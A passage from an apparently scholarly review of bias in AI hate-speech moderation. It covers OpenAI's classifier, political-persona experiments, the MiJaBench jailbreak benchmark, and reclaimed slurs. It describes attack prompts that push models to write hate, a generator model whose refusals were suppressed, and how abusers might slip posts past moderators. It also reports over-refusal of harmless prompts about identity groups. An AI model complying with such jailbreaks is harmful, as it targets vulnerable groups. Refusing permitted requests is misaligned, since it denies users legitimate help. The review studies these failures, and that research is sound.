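Training data are a more likely cause of the first gap, and OpenAI described the problem before Rozado's audit. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that an earlier version of the service classified the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. In another case, 17 of the 21 training examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, and the model learned to flag the phrase alone.

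To fix this, they wrote artificial examples from templates that attach a negative trait to a subject. They filled in the subject with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The contrast taught the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is enough to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the model's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a 0-to-1 measure that rewards catching hateful text without false alarms. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real use then raised it to 0.843.

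Those numbers measure overall detection, not how far the bias between groups shrank. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not eliminate this bias, and OpenAI repeated in 2026 that some may remain. The remedy could even have widened the gaps that Rozado found, because it compares people with objects rather than one group with another. If the blank named women more often than men, the model would have learned that the same adjective is hateful about women and unremarkable about men. This is only a possibility, since OpenAI has not published the list of groups it used, but Rozado's test sentences had almost the same form as those used in the remedy.

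Some of the differences may also be correct. A group with a history of persecution may have more to fear from an insult than graduate students do, and a platform could reasonably set a lower threshold for it. This argument is much stronger for mild insults than for calls to exterminate people, which are dangerous whoever the target is. If differences in harm explained the gaps, the gaps should shrink as the sentences become more violent. Fasching and Lelkes included violent endings but pooled the results. They are now examining calls to violence separately and comparing the systems' scores with human judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

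The remaining cause to consider is the moderator's own value leanings. The gap between the two parties is the result most likely to reflect them, since neither OpenAI's rules nor vulnerability explains it. But the gap is small and could equally come from how people write about the parties online. The later version of the same service gave low scores to insults to woke people, which doesn't suggest a general leaning to the left. Giving a model a political persona tests for such leanings more directly than swapping the targets of insults.

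### What a hostile user could gain

Because of these gaps, users can attack poorly protected groups with less risk of removal, and they don't need to disguise the abuse. On OpenAI's service, insults to woke people averaged just above the threshold of about 0.40, so many of those sentences probably scored too low to be flagged. The same sentences about Christians averaged about twice the threshold.

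These gaps don't help a user who wants to abuse a well-protected group, because switching to another target would defeat the purpose. The user would have to keep the same target and insult and add something that lowers the score, such as support for a cause the moderator favours. None of these audits tested whether that works. Even if a moderator is stricter about insults to one group than another, praising the first group may not hide an attack on the second.

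The closest evidence comes from compliments. OpenAI's service gave average scores between 0.02 and 0.14 to compliments that referred to Black people by a slur, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them at least 0.86. OpenAI's service gave 0.03 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members, while Mistral's gave it more than 0.99. Many platforms forbid praise of such organisations, so a friendly tone can evidently get some prohibited content past a moderator. But the compliment replaced the insult in these sentences, so the harm changed along with the wording. The effect looks modest in real posts. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of each service's misses and attributed between 4% and 9% of them to positive words, fewer than they attributed to implied hate.

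In the commercial services, the names of minorities usually raised a post's score, so claiming to defend gay people or Muslims might make a hostile post more likely to be flagged. The slogans of a political cause could have a different effect, because they appear in different kinds of text from the names of the people it defends.

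## Moderators instructed to take a political viewpoint

Because Rozado compared insults aimed at different groups, the gaps could have causes other than the moderator's politics. Civelli and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the posts the same and changing the moderator's persona, the person that the prompt describes and tells the model to play.

### Choosing the personas

The study began with PersonaHub, a public collection of 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of imaginary people. Six models each took the Political Compass Test in the role of every person described. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements, and their answers are used to calculate an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian).

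For general hate speech, the team selected 100 personas from each corner of the political compass: authoritarian left, authoritarian right, libertarian left and libertarian right. They ranked personas by distance from the centre (60% of the weight) and by how similar in strength their economic and social views were (40%), so a persona with strong economic views but neutral social ones ranked low. For attacks on political groups, they ignored the social score and took the 200 personas furthest left on economics and the 200 furthest right.

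Many of the persona descriptions are hardly political. The authoritarian left examples include an old-fashioned school principal, and the libertarian left examples include a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. "Left" and "right" therefore refer to how a model answered the questionnaire when given a persona. The team also selected personas separately for each model, so one model's left personas may differ from another's.

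Three text models judged 10,000 posts, some hateful and some harmless. They also judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human labellers had marked as hateful. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. Three other models, which can also read images, judged 458 memes. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

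### Accuracy and readiness to flag

Adding personas changed the text models' average accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Two of the three image models were just as stable. The accuracy of the third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 64% to 57%, and it missed more than 90% of the hateful memes under every type of persona.

Accuracy stayed stable, but the kinds of error changed. The table compares two opposite corners of the political compass on the 10,000 posts. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall, precision and flagging rates.

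| Model | Personas | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Authoritarian right | 31% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Libertarian left | 28% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Authoritarian right | 26% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Libertarian left | 20% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Authoritarian right | 26% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Libertarian left | 17% | 24% | 1.7 |

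Under libertarian left personas, each model caught more hate and wrongly flagged more harmless posts. Harmless posts outnumbered hateful ones by more than three to one, so a small rise in the false alarm rate cancelled a larger fall in the miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B's d′, which measures how well it told hateful posts from harmless ones, stayed the same, so the personas only lowered its threshold for flagging a post. Llama-3.1-70B's d′ rose slightly, so the personas made it a little better at telling the two apart as well as stricter.

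Civelli and colleagues report that left personas flagged posts more readily than right ones, but whether a persona was authoritarian or libertarian mattered about as much. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 32% of posts under authoritarian right personas, 35% under authoritarian left ones, 35% under libertarian right ones and 37% under libertarian left ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged slightly more under authoritarian right personas than under authoritarian left ones. Libertarian left personas flagged the most in five of the six models.

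### Agreement within a political camp

To find out whether personas with similar politics also reached similar verdicts, the team compared every pair of personas using Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two personas each flag 30% of posts. They would agree on 58% of posts by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 93%, κ is 0.83.

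| Model | General posts, same corner | General posts, different corners | Political posts, same side | Political posts, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

On general posts, the larger text models agreed more within each corner. On political posts, agreement fell within each side and fell further between the two sides. Under Llama-3.1-70B, at least one persona dissented on 96% of the political posts. All the differences are statistically significant, but the test treats the pairs as independent even though each persona appears in hundreds of them. The size of the gaps is therefore a better guide than the significance levels.

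Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), three of the same researchers, had earlier concluded in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* that political personas hardly affect hate speech detection. They tested a single small image model on memes and found agreement (κ) of 0.86 within corners and 0.85 between them. The larger study gave almost the same figures for that model, so the two studies don't conflict. The stronger effects come from larger models and from posts about politics.

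### Attacks on political groups

Civelli and colleagues report odds ratios for the 688 political posts. The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 61% of attacks on left-wingers under left personas and 41% under right personas. The odds are 1.58 and 0.71, so the odds ratio is 1.58/0.71, or 2.2. A ratio above 1 means left personas flagged more, and a ratio below 1 means right personas did.

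| Target of the attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged more attacks under left personas than under right personas, whoever the target was, including Republicans and conservatives. The model applied a lower threshold for flagging under left personas, which is a political difference but does not give either side special protection. Lowering the threshold for the right personas would remove most of this difference.

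In the two larger models, left and right personas each flagged more attacks on their own side, a pattern that no single change of threshold could produce. Civelli and colleagues call this defensive bias. It resembles a value-induced blind spot because the extra misses are concentrated on hostility towards the persona's opponents, the hostility its politics would make seem most acceptable.

Dividing the odds ratio for left-wingers by the one for right-wingers helps distinguish taking sides from differences in strictness. If the personas differed only in strictness, the quotient would be about 1. It is 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.2 for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. So even the small model took sides slightly, but strictness explains most of its result.

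The results for these posts don't show whether left or right personas biased Llama-3.1-70B more, because they don't include the model's verdicts without a persona. Under right personas, it missed 59% of attacks on left-wingers and 24% of attacks on right-wingers. Under left personas, it missed 39% and 37%. The gap is larger under right personas, but the attacks on the two groups were different posts, and those on right-wingers may have been easier to recognise. If so, an equal bias on both sides would produce a large gap under right personas and almost none under left ones.

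This test also had no harmless political posts, so it can't show whether a right persona is better at recognising hatred of the right or just flags any harsh criticism of the right. The same is true of a left persona and the left. Either behaviour would reduce missed hatred of the persona's own side, but flagging all harsh criticism would also remove legitimate political argument.

### Small models that protected everyone more

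Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024), in *SUBDATA*, tested whether giving a model a political persona changes which statements about ten identity groups it flags. They expected left-wing personas to flag more statements about minorities, and right-wing personas to flag more about men, Christians and white people. They gave each of three small models 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing personas, and had every persona judge 25,000 statements, 2,500 for each group.

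On all three models, left personas flagged more statements about each of the ten groups than right personas did. With Mistral-7B, left personas flagged 55% of the statements about Black people and right personas flagged 47%. For statements about white people, the figures were 52% and 44%. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the left personas generally had a stricter threshold. The overall odds ratios were 1.36 for Mistral-7B and only 1.07 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

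Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on political posts, but the two research teams overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. The effect on that model was much larger for attacks on political groups, with an overall odds ratio of 2.0. A political persona apparently matters more when the post is about politics. For identity groups, the choice of model mattered far more than the persona. Averaged over both sides, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 49% of the statements and Qwen2.5-7B 20%.

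### Changing the leaning through training

The prediction that each side would protect different groups came from an experiment without personas. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave four versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, additional training on different political text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed text that a classifier labelled as hateful. They then trained every version on the same labelled examples of hate speech, so the versions differed only in the political text used to train them.

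Overall performance hardly differed between the models, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts) between 88.3% and 88.8%. The differences by target group were also small. Averaged across the news and Reddit versions, the left-leaning models scored 1.5 points higher than the right-leaning ones on posts about Black people and 1.4 points higher on posts about LGBTQ+ people. The right-leaning models scored 0.9 points higher on posts about Christians and on posts about white people.

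Feng and colleagues also report that right-leaning models tended to be better at detecting hatred of men. Of the four versions, the one trained on right-leaning news did score best, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored worst. Some of the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

These models had no instructions to act like a partisan, which makes them a better guide to a leaning acquired in training. But the additional text could also have taught them different words and facts. A model that has read many complaints about racism may catch more racist posts because it recognises more of the language. The persona experiments rule out that explanation, because the model's knowledge stays fixed, but they introduce the possibility of role-play. Neither method isolates a model's own values. (Combining the partisan versions produced slightly better results than any one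 of them, an early argument for using a panel of different models.)

### Role-play and default leanings

Civelli and colleagues prompted the model to judge as the described person would, with that person's sensitivity to hateful content. A model with no political leaning could therefore produce defensive bias by predicting how a partisan would react. Larger models are usually better at playing a role, which would also explain why their judgements were more clearly partisan.

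A model instructed to moderate as a Democrat or a Republican may exaggerate how much the two differ. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that Democrats and Republicans largely agree about which hate speech should be censored by platforms, but wrongly believe that they disagree. A model that learned from what partisans write about each other could easily reproduce the imagined disagreement.

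Real people show milder versions of both patterns. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed invented hateful posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. The kind of message and its severity mattered most, but partisans also somewhat favoured their own side. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) studied false headlines instead of hate. It found that Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want a headline removed even when they agreed it was false, which is a difference in their threshold for removal. It also found some evidence that Democrats preferred to leave up false headlines that helped their own party.

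Demartini, who led the persona research, concludes more broadly in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that there is an "underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives" when they judge hateful comments. The experiments support this for models given a political persona. A platform's AI moderator normally has no such persona, so the risk depends on the model's default leaning, which is difficult to measure.

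*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six leading models on survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

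Models lean left under the usual survey prompt, but adding one sentence about the questioner can reverse that lean. A moderation prompt contains written rules and a post, and perhaps no questioner. The survey results therefore don't establish how far a model leans when it moderates, or even in which direction.

### How much the personas exaggerate

Civelli and colleagues chose extreme personas, so the gaps they found are probably larger than ordinary political differences would produce. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with five political roles, including a centrist one, and used 300 variations of the prompt wording for each role. The roles moved one model's economic score from −7.4 to 6.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. They affected hate speech verdicts much less, accounting for a standard deviation of at most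 0.13 in the predicted probability of hate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Debevc and colleagues call this effect modest, and rewording the instructions without changing their politics had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10 on seven of the eight models. But the 0.13 is a shift in the average over the whole test set, which could move many borderline posts across a threshold. The test also pooled ten identity groups and included no political ones, so it couldn't have detected defensive bias.

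The questionnaire may be another reason for caution about the effect of model size. Only 18 of its 62 statements affect the economic score, which Civelli and colleagues used to choose personas for the political posts. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested showed no consistent political direction in its answers, and small models in general followed their roles less clearly. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's "left" and "right" personas may therefore have scored as extreme because of noise, which would make side-taking harder to detect in that model. The evidence covers only three text models from two developers, so it is plausible but not established that defensive bias grows with model size.

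### A political disguise

These experiments varied the moderator's political viewpoint and compared targets. Like the audits of target groups, they didn't test the effect of disguising an attack, because none compared an attack with an otherwise identical version that included a slogan or a declaration of political loyalty.

Researchers could test this by adding a step to the persona method. They could take hateful posts about a group with no strong party association, then add a left-wing phrase to one copy of each post and a right-wing phrase of similar length to another. The same model would judge all the copies with a left-wing persona, a right-wing persona and no persona, along with harmless posts altered in the same way. If the moderator's values caused the misses, each phrase should lower the flagging rate mainly under personas that share its politics. If a phrase lowered the rate equally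 in all three conditions, word statistics would be the more likely cause.

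## Whether safety training protects some groups more than others

Unlike a political persona, which lasts only as long as the prompt that assigns it, safety tuning changes the model itself, before any platform gives it rules to apply. Several research teams argue that this training creates blind spots because it teaches models to protect some groups more than others. Most of their evidence comes from asking chatbots to write hate. This evidence bears on moderation only indirectly, because recognising hate in other people's posts is a different task.

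### MiJaBench

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim with MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 prompts designed to make a model write hate about one of 16 minority groups. The English part covers 13 groups and the Portuguese part nine, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. A language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement from an existing collection with a fictional setting and one of four attack strategies, and the prompts for each group included all four strategies.

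The team gave the prompts to 14 models from 2024 and 2025: four sizes each of Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three language models then labelled each reply safe or unsafe by vote, and their labels matched human labels on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 replies. A model's defence rate is the share of its replies that were safe.

Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42 percentage points depending on the target. Black people generally had the best protection and physically disabled people some of the worst. In the largest models, the defence rate was at least 15 points above the model's average for Black people and 7 to 20 points below it for physically disabled people. The table gives averages for the groups that appear in both languages.

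| Target group | English: points above or below average | Portuguese: points above or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The range across groups is 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese, but the groups rank similarly in both languages. Brito and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the group's identity and not just to English wording, which counts against the simplest explanation based on word statistics. They suspect the gaps are smaller in Portuguese because safety training relies mainly on English text.

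### How well the prompts match

The attacks used the same strategies for every group but different hateful statements, although Brito and colleagues describe them as identical apart from the target. The team drew 2,000 statements about each group separately, so the statements about some groups may be milder. One published example about Asians starts from a remark about height, while one about people from the Middle East starts from an accusation that Muslims teach their children to hate. A model could comply more often with the first kind of prompt because the hostility is harder to recognise. The 42 points therefore reflect differences in the statements as well as in protection.

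Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by turning requests for harmful text from an existing dataset into 800 templates and changing only the name of the target group, across 41 groups. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. The models refused requests about Mexicans more often than those about Americans, Canadians or the French. Gemini and Llama refused requests about transgender people more often than those about men or women, while GPT-4o showed no clear difference by gender. Refusals are therefore unequal even when the requests differ only in the group named. But the study didn't include disabled people, so it can't confirm the lowest places in MiJaBench's ranking.

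Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and also found weaker protection for disabled people. Their result is only partly independent of MiJaBench's, because they took the relevant statements from ToxiGen, which was also the source for MiJaBench's English prompts. If ToxiGen's statements about disability are unusually hard to recognise, both studies would show the same gap. But protection for disabled people was also below average on MiJaBench's Portuguese prompts, which came from another collection, so ToxiGen is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

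Al Hasan and Biswas also tested harmless prompts, which MiJaBench lacks. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jews, more than for any other group. An older Llama model refused to respond to someone's statement of pride in being Jewish. Yet Llama-3.1-8B also complied with a higher share of hostile prompts about Jews (0.19%) than about Muslims (0.04%). Although both rates are tiny, they suggest that frequent refusals don't necessarily protect a group. Across all 21 models, refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03).

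### Larger models and wider gaps

The gaps on MiJaBench grew with model size. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had a defence rate of 2%, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a rate of 16%. The spread between groups (the standard deviation) rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. The larger model's defence rate was 31% for Black people, but only 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities. In the Gemma family, the spread rose from 2.5 to almost 9.5 points.

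Some of this widening comes from the overall rise in refusals, because a model that refuses almost nothing treats all groups alike. If the larger Qwen model had refused eight times as many prompts about every group, the spread would have grown eightfold, to 3.2 points. It grew about fifteenfold, so some groups gained much more than others. Disabled people also gained a little protection, so the gap widened without leaving them worse off.

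The one-billion-parameter Llama model had a defence rate of 36%, higher than the largest Qwen and Gemma models and GPT-4o mini, with a spread of 5.9 points across groups, so a model's size doesn't make wide gaps inevitable. How a developer trains a model probably matters more than its size. Al Hasan and Biswas reached a similar view after finding that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family across sizes and generations.

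### Whether models learn a general idea of harm

Brito and colleagues infer that models learn safeguards group by group instead of learning a general idea of harm. They argue that a model that rejected xenophobia in general would protect Chinese people about as well as Mexicans, but the models they tested protected Mexicans much better. They attribute the gaps to training data dominated by American debates, in which racial justice is far more prominent than disability. The gaps are consistent with group-by-group learning, but a model with a general idea of harm could also produce them if it recognised hostility towards some groups more easily than towards others.

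Their remedy, preference training, tests the inference more directly. It gives a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The team applied this to the one-billion-parameter Llama model, using that model's own harmful replies as the worse answers and Gemini's refusals as the better ones.

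Researchers left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data, then tested the model on those prompts. Its defence rate rose from 32% to 73%. In a second experiment, they left out the attack strategy that the model resisted least, and its defence rate against that strategy rose from 6% to 39%.

Brito and colleagues take this as proof that even a small model can learn a general idea of harm, and that current training methods are at fault when it doesn't. But the prompts about Native Americans came from the same generator as the training prompts and used the same settings and strategies, so the model may have learned only to refuse anything written in MiJaBench's style. Such a model would score 100%, because the test has no harmless prompts. The team acknowledges that it couldn't measure over-refusal and doesn't know how the training affected the model's other abilities. The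 experiment also left only one group out of training, and a higher defence rate for that group doesn't show that the gaps between groups narrowed.

### Before and after safety tuning

MiJaBench can't show that safety tuning caused the gaps, because Brito and colleagues tested only finished models. In *BiasJailbreak*, Lee and Seong (2024) found that GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests varied with the identity named in the request. They attribute this to biases that developers introduced for safety, but concede that the origin is "difficult to pinpoint" and could also be pretraining data or system prompts.

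Differences between developers' models are weak evidence that safety training protects some groups more than others. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes in which a member of one group mocks another group, then swapped the groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate differed by 67.5 percentage points depending on whether the rich mocked the poor or the poor mocked the rich. The difference was 3.8 points for Grok 4, which the team included because it has fewer restrictions. Grok's gaps were 10 points or less in nine of the ten categories, but 25 points for jokes between Black and white people. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) uses a similar contrast between Grok and other developers' models to argue that safety tuning suppresses stereotypes only in some tasks. But these models also learned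 from different text, and a model that seldom refuses can't have large gaps in its refusal rates.

Settling the question would require measuring the same model before and after safety tuning:

effect of tuning = (refusal rate for group A − refusal rate for group B) after tuning − (the same difference) before tuning

Comparing models before and after safety tuning can mislead, because models without the tuning refuse very little. Their refusal rates therefore differ little between groups, and any gap that appears later will seem to come from the tuning. Researchers would also have to vary the safety data to find out what in it produced the gap.

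The closest experiment varied the training data, though it used small, old models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) took three models with little or no safety training and trained each in three ways on Anthropic's collection of human preferences. The first version used only examples of helpful answers. The second added examples meant to teach harmlessness. The third used both kinds but omitted every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms.

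| Model | Prompts | Refused after helpful examples only | Refused after both kinds | Refused after both kinds, without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16% | 17% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26% | 21% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 63% | 59% |

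The harmlessness examples produced almost all the refusals, and refusal rates varied by group. When safe questions differed only in the group they named, GPT-2 refused 92% of those containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older". Terms such as "young" were more common in the helpful examples, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness examples. Omitting the identity terms lowered refusals of safe questions for almost every group.

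This is good evidence that safety data can create differences between groups through word statistics, much as Jigsaw's early classifier learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. However, the experiment found these differences in over-refusal and didn't measure whether the models wrote hate more readily about groups that the safety data seldom mentioned. Omitting the identity terms also made GPT-2 less cautious but no better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, as its d′ stayed at 0.7.

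The training examples were also poor. Chehbouni and colleagues read roughly 4,200 of the answers that people had preferred as more harmless and judged only 12% acceptable. Another 44% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and the remaining 44% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Safety training may work better for developers with better data.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how readily one model refuses to write hate about different groups before and after safety tuning. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a related comparison using Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut the model's agreement with explicit statements linking Black people to guilt, weapons and other negative ideas from 50% to 8%. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with good and bad things, it paired "black" with the bad ones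 64% of the time before post-training and 91% after.

The internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model suggested a reason. After training, the model tended to treat the ambiguous words as colours, which Sun and colleagues think left its safeguards inactive. When the test used names typical of Black and white people, the trained 70B model made the biased pairing 39% of the time, less than chance. If safeguards depend on a model detecting that a text concerns race, they may fail on hate that never names its target. However, the experiment tested word associations, not moderation.

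The full test is feasible with OLMo 3, a family of models from AllenAI, because the institute has released the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses these copies to trace gender stereotypes about jobs. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that one OLMo model developed a preference for harmless options only at the preference-training stage. Another version went through the same stages but never did, probably because the responses in its preference data were ranked by the quality of their reasoning instead of by the assistant's conduct.

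Other results suggest that some biases form earlier. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tracks the neurons associated with social bias through eight copies of OLMo 3 7B and reports that later training hardly changed where they were. Later training may therefore mainly change how a model acts on associations it already has. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) supports this with its finding that an OLMo model refused more sensitive cultural questions as training progressed, but its remaining answers did not become less accurate.

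### Refusing to write hate and recognising it

The making of MiJaBench illustrates that a model can recognise harmful text and still help to produce it. Qwen-3-235B wrote all the hostile prompts after the team suppressed its refusals. It was then the most accurate single judge of the replies, matching the human labels 90.5% of the time. This judging was easier than moderation, because the model's instructions stated that every request was malicious.

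*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) offers an explanation, with evidence that recognising a concept and acting on it are separate processes inside a model and that the connection between them varies by developer. A refusal test measures both processes together. A model judging a post for a platform doesn't have to resist an instruction to write hate, so a weakness in refusing may not affect its verdict.

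The groups at a disadvantage also differ between the two tests. Disabled people are near the bottom of MiJaBench's refusal ranking, but none of the four models in Wang and Song's detection test clearly missed more attacks on them than on other groups. Women were protected less than average in both tests, at least in English. The two tests used different models, and Wang and Song's sentences were so easy that most models could show only small gaps between groups. A fair comparison would have one model perform both tasks with the same hateful statements. Until someone does this, a platform can't assume that a model that reliably refuses to write hate against a group will also recognise it.

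Safety-tuned models do not appear to be worse at detecting hate overall. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models with strong safety tuning to "uncensored" models with very little, all of them assigned political personas. The safety-tuned models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) had reported 78.7% for the safety-tuned models in the preprint, so the revision removed two-thirds of the lead. The safety-tuned models were also harder to sway with a persona. Accuracy varied widely between target groups, and the researchers caution against attributing the differences between the two kinds of model to safety tuning alone.

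## Slurs used by the groups they target

The right verdict on a post containing a slur may depend on who wrote it, as well as on what it says and whom it is about. A sentence containing a reclaimed slur can be friendly when a member of the targeted group writes it and insulting when an outsider does. An AI moderator usually has only the text, so a hostile outsider could in principle pass as a member of the group.

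### An exemption for speakers nobody can verify

Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans slurs but lets people use them about themselves or in an empowering way. Meta may remove the post if the speaker's intention is unclear. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* adds that reviewers' guidance permits slurs used in an explicitly positive way. These rules don't require proof that the poster belongs to the group, so an outsider's post can qualify by imitating self-reference or affection.

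Human reviewers have little more information. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta explained that it doesn't ask reviewers to infer a speaker's intent, although they may consider intent that the content itself makes clear. The poem filled eight images. Meta's software flagged one that contained two slurs, and a reviewer who couldn't see the other seven removed it. A second reviewer upheld the removal, and Meta restored the image only after the Board took up the case.

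The value of a claim of membership as evidence depends on how often outsiders make the same claim:

odds that the author is a member, given the claim = odds before the claim × (share of members who make it / share of outsiders who make it)

Suppose members of a targeted group and outsiders write equal numbers of posts containing a slur for that group, and 30% of the members' posts mention their membership. If 1% of the outsiders' posts falsely claim membership, the odds that a claim is true are 30 to 1. If outsiders learn that moderators exempt members and make the claim in 30% of their posts, the odds fall to even and the claim is no longer evidence of membership. Even a true claim doesn't show that a post is harmless, because members also use slurs to insult one another.

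The documented errors are mostly wrongful removals. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five of them, only one in English. A drag queen in a Greek podcast clip and a Turkish speaker filming in Berlin had each used a slur for gay men to describe themselves. A video from India told the story of a Dalit revolutionary whose caste name is also used as a slur. Meta restored all five posts, as it had restored the one in Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). It restored one of the five, from Ecuador, because the word is often affectionate there, apparently without anyone establishing who the speaker was. But all five cases began with appeals from people whose posts Meta had removed, so they could not have revealed a post that Meta left up because its author pretended to belong to the targeted group.

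### Labels from the communities themselves

Chance and Chang measured this over-flagging in their audit, using 100 posts each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each person judged posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. One question asked them to assume that the post's author belonged to that community and decide whether the slur was used in a reclaimed way. Chance and Chang treated the majority answer as correct, which classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

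The researchers tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. Across all three slurs, agreement with the labels (κ) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A system that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service were right more often, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

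The next table compares the systems' agreement with that of the community members. Krippendorff's α measures agreement among several people and can be read like κ.

| Slur | Agreement among community members (α) | Agreement between the systems and the majority label (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three |
| f-word | 0.10 | Positive for some model families, negative for others |
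| n-word | −0.03 | Negative for nearly every system, 0.04 at best |

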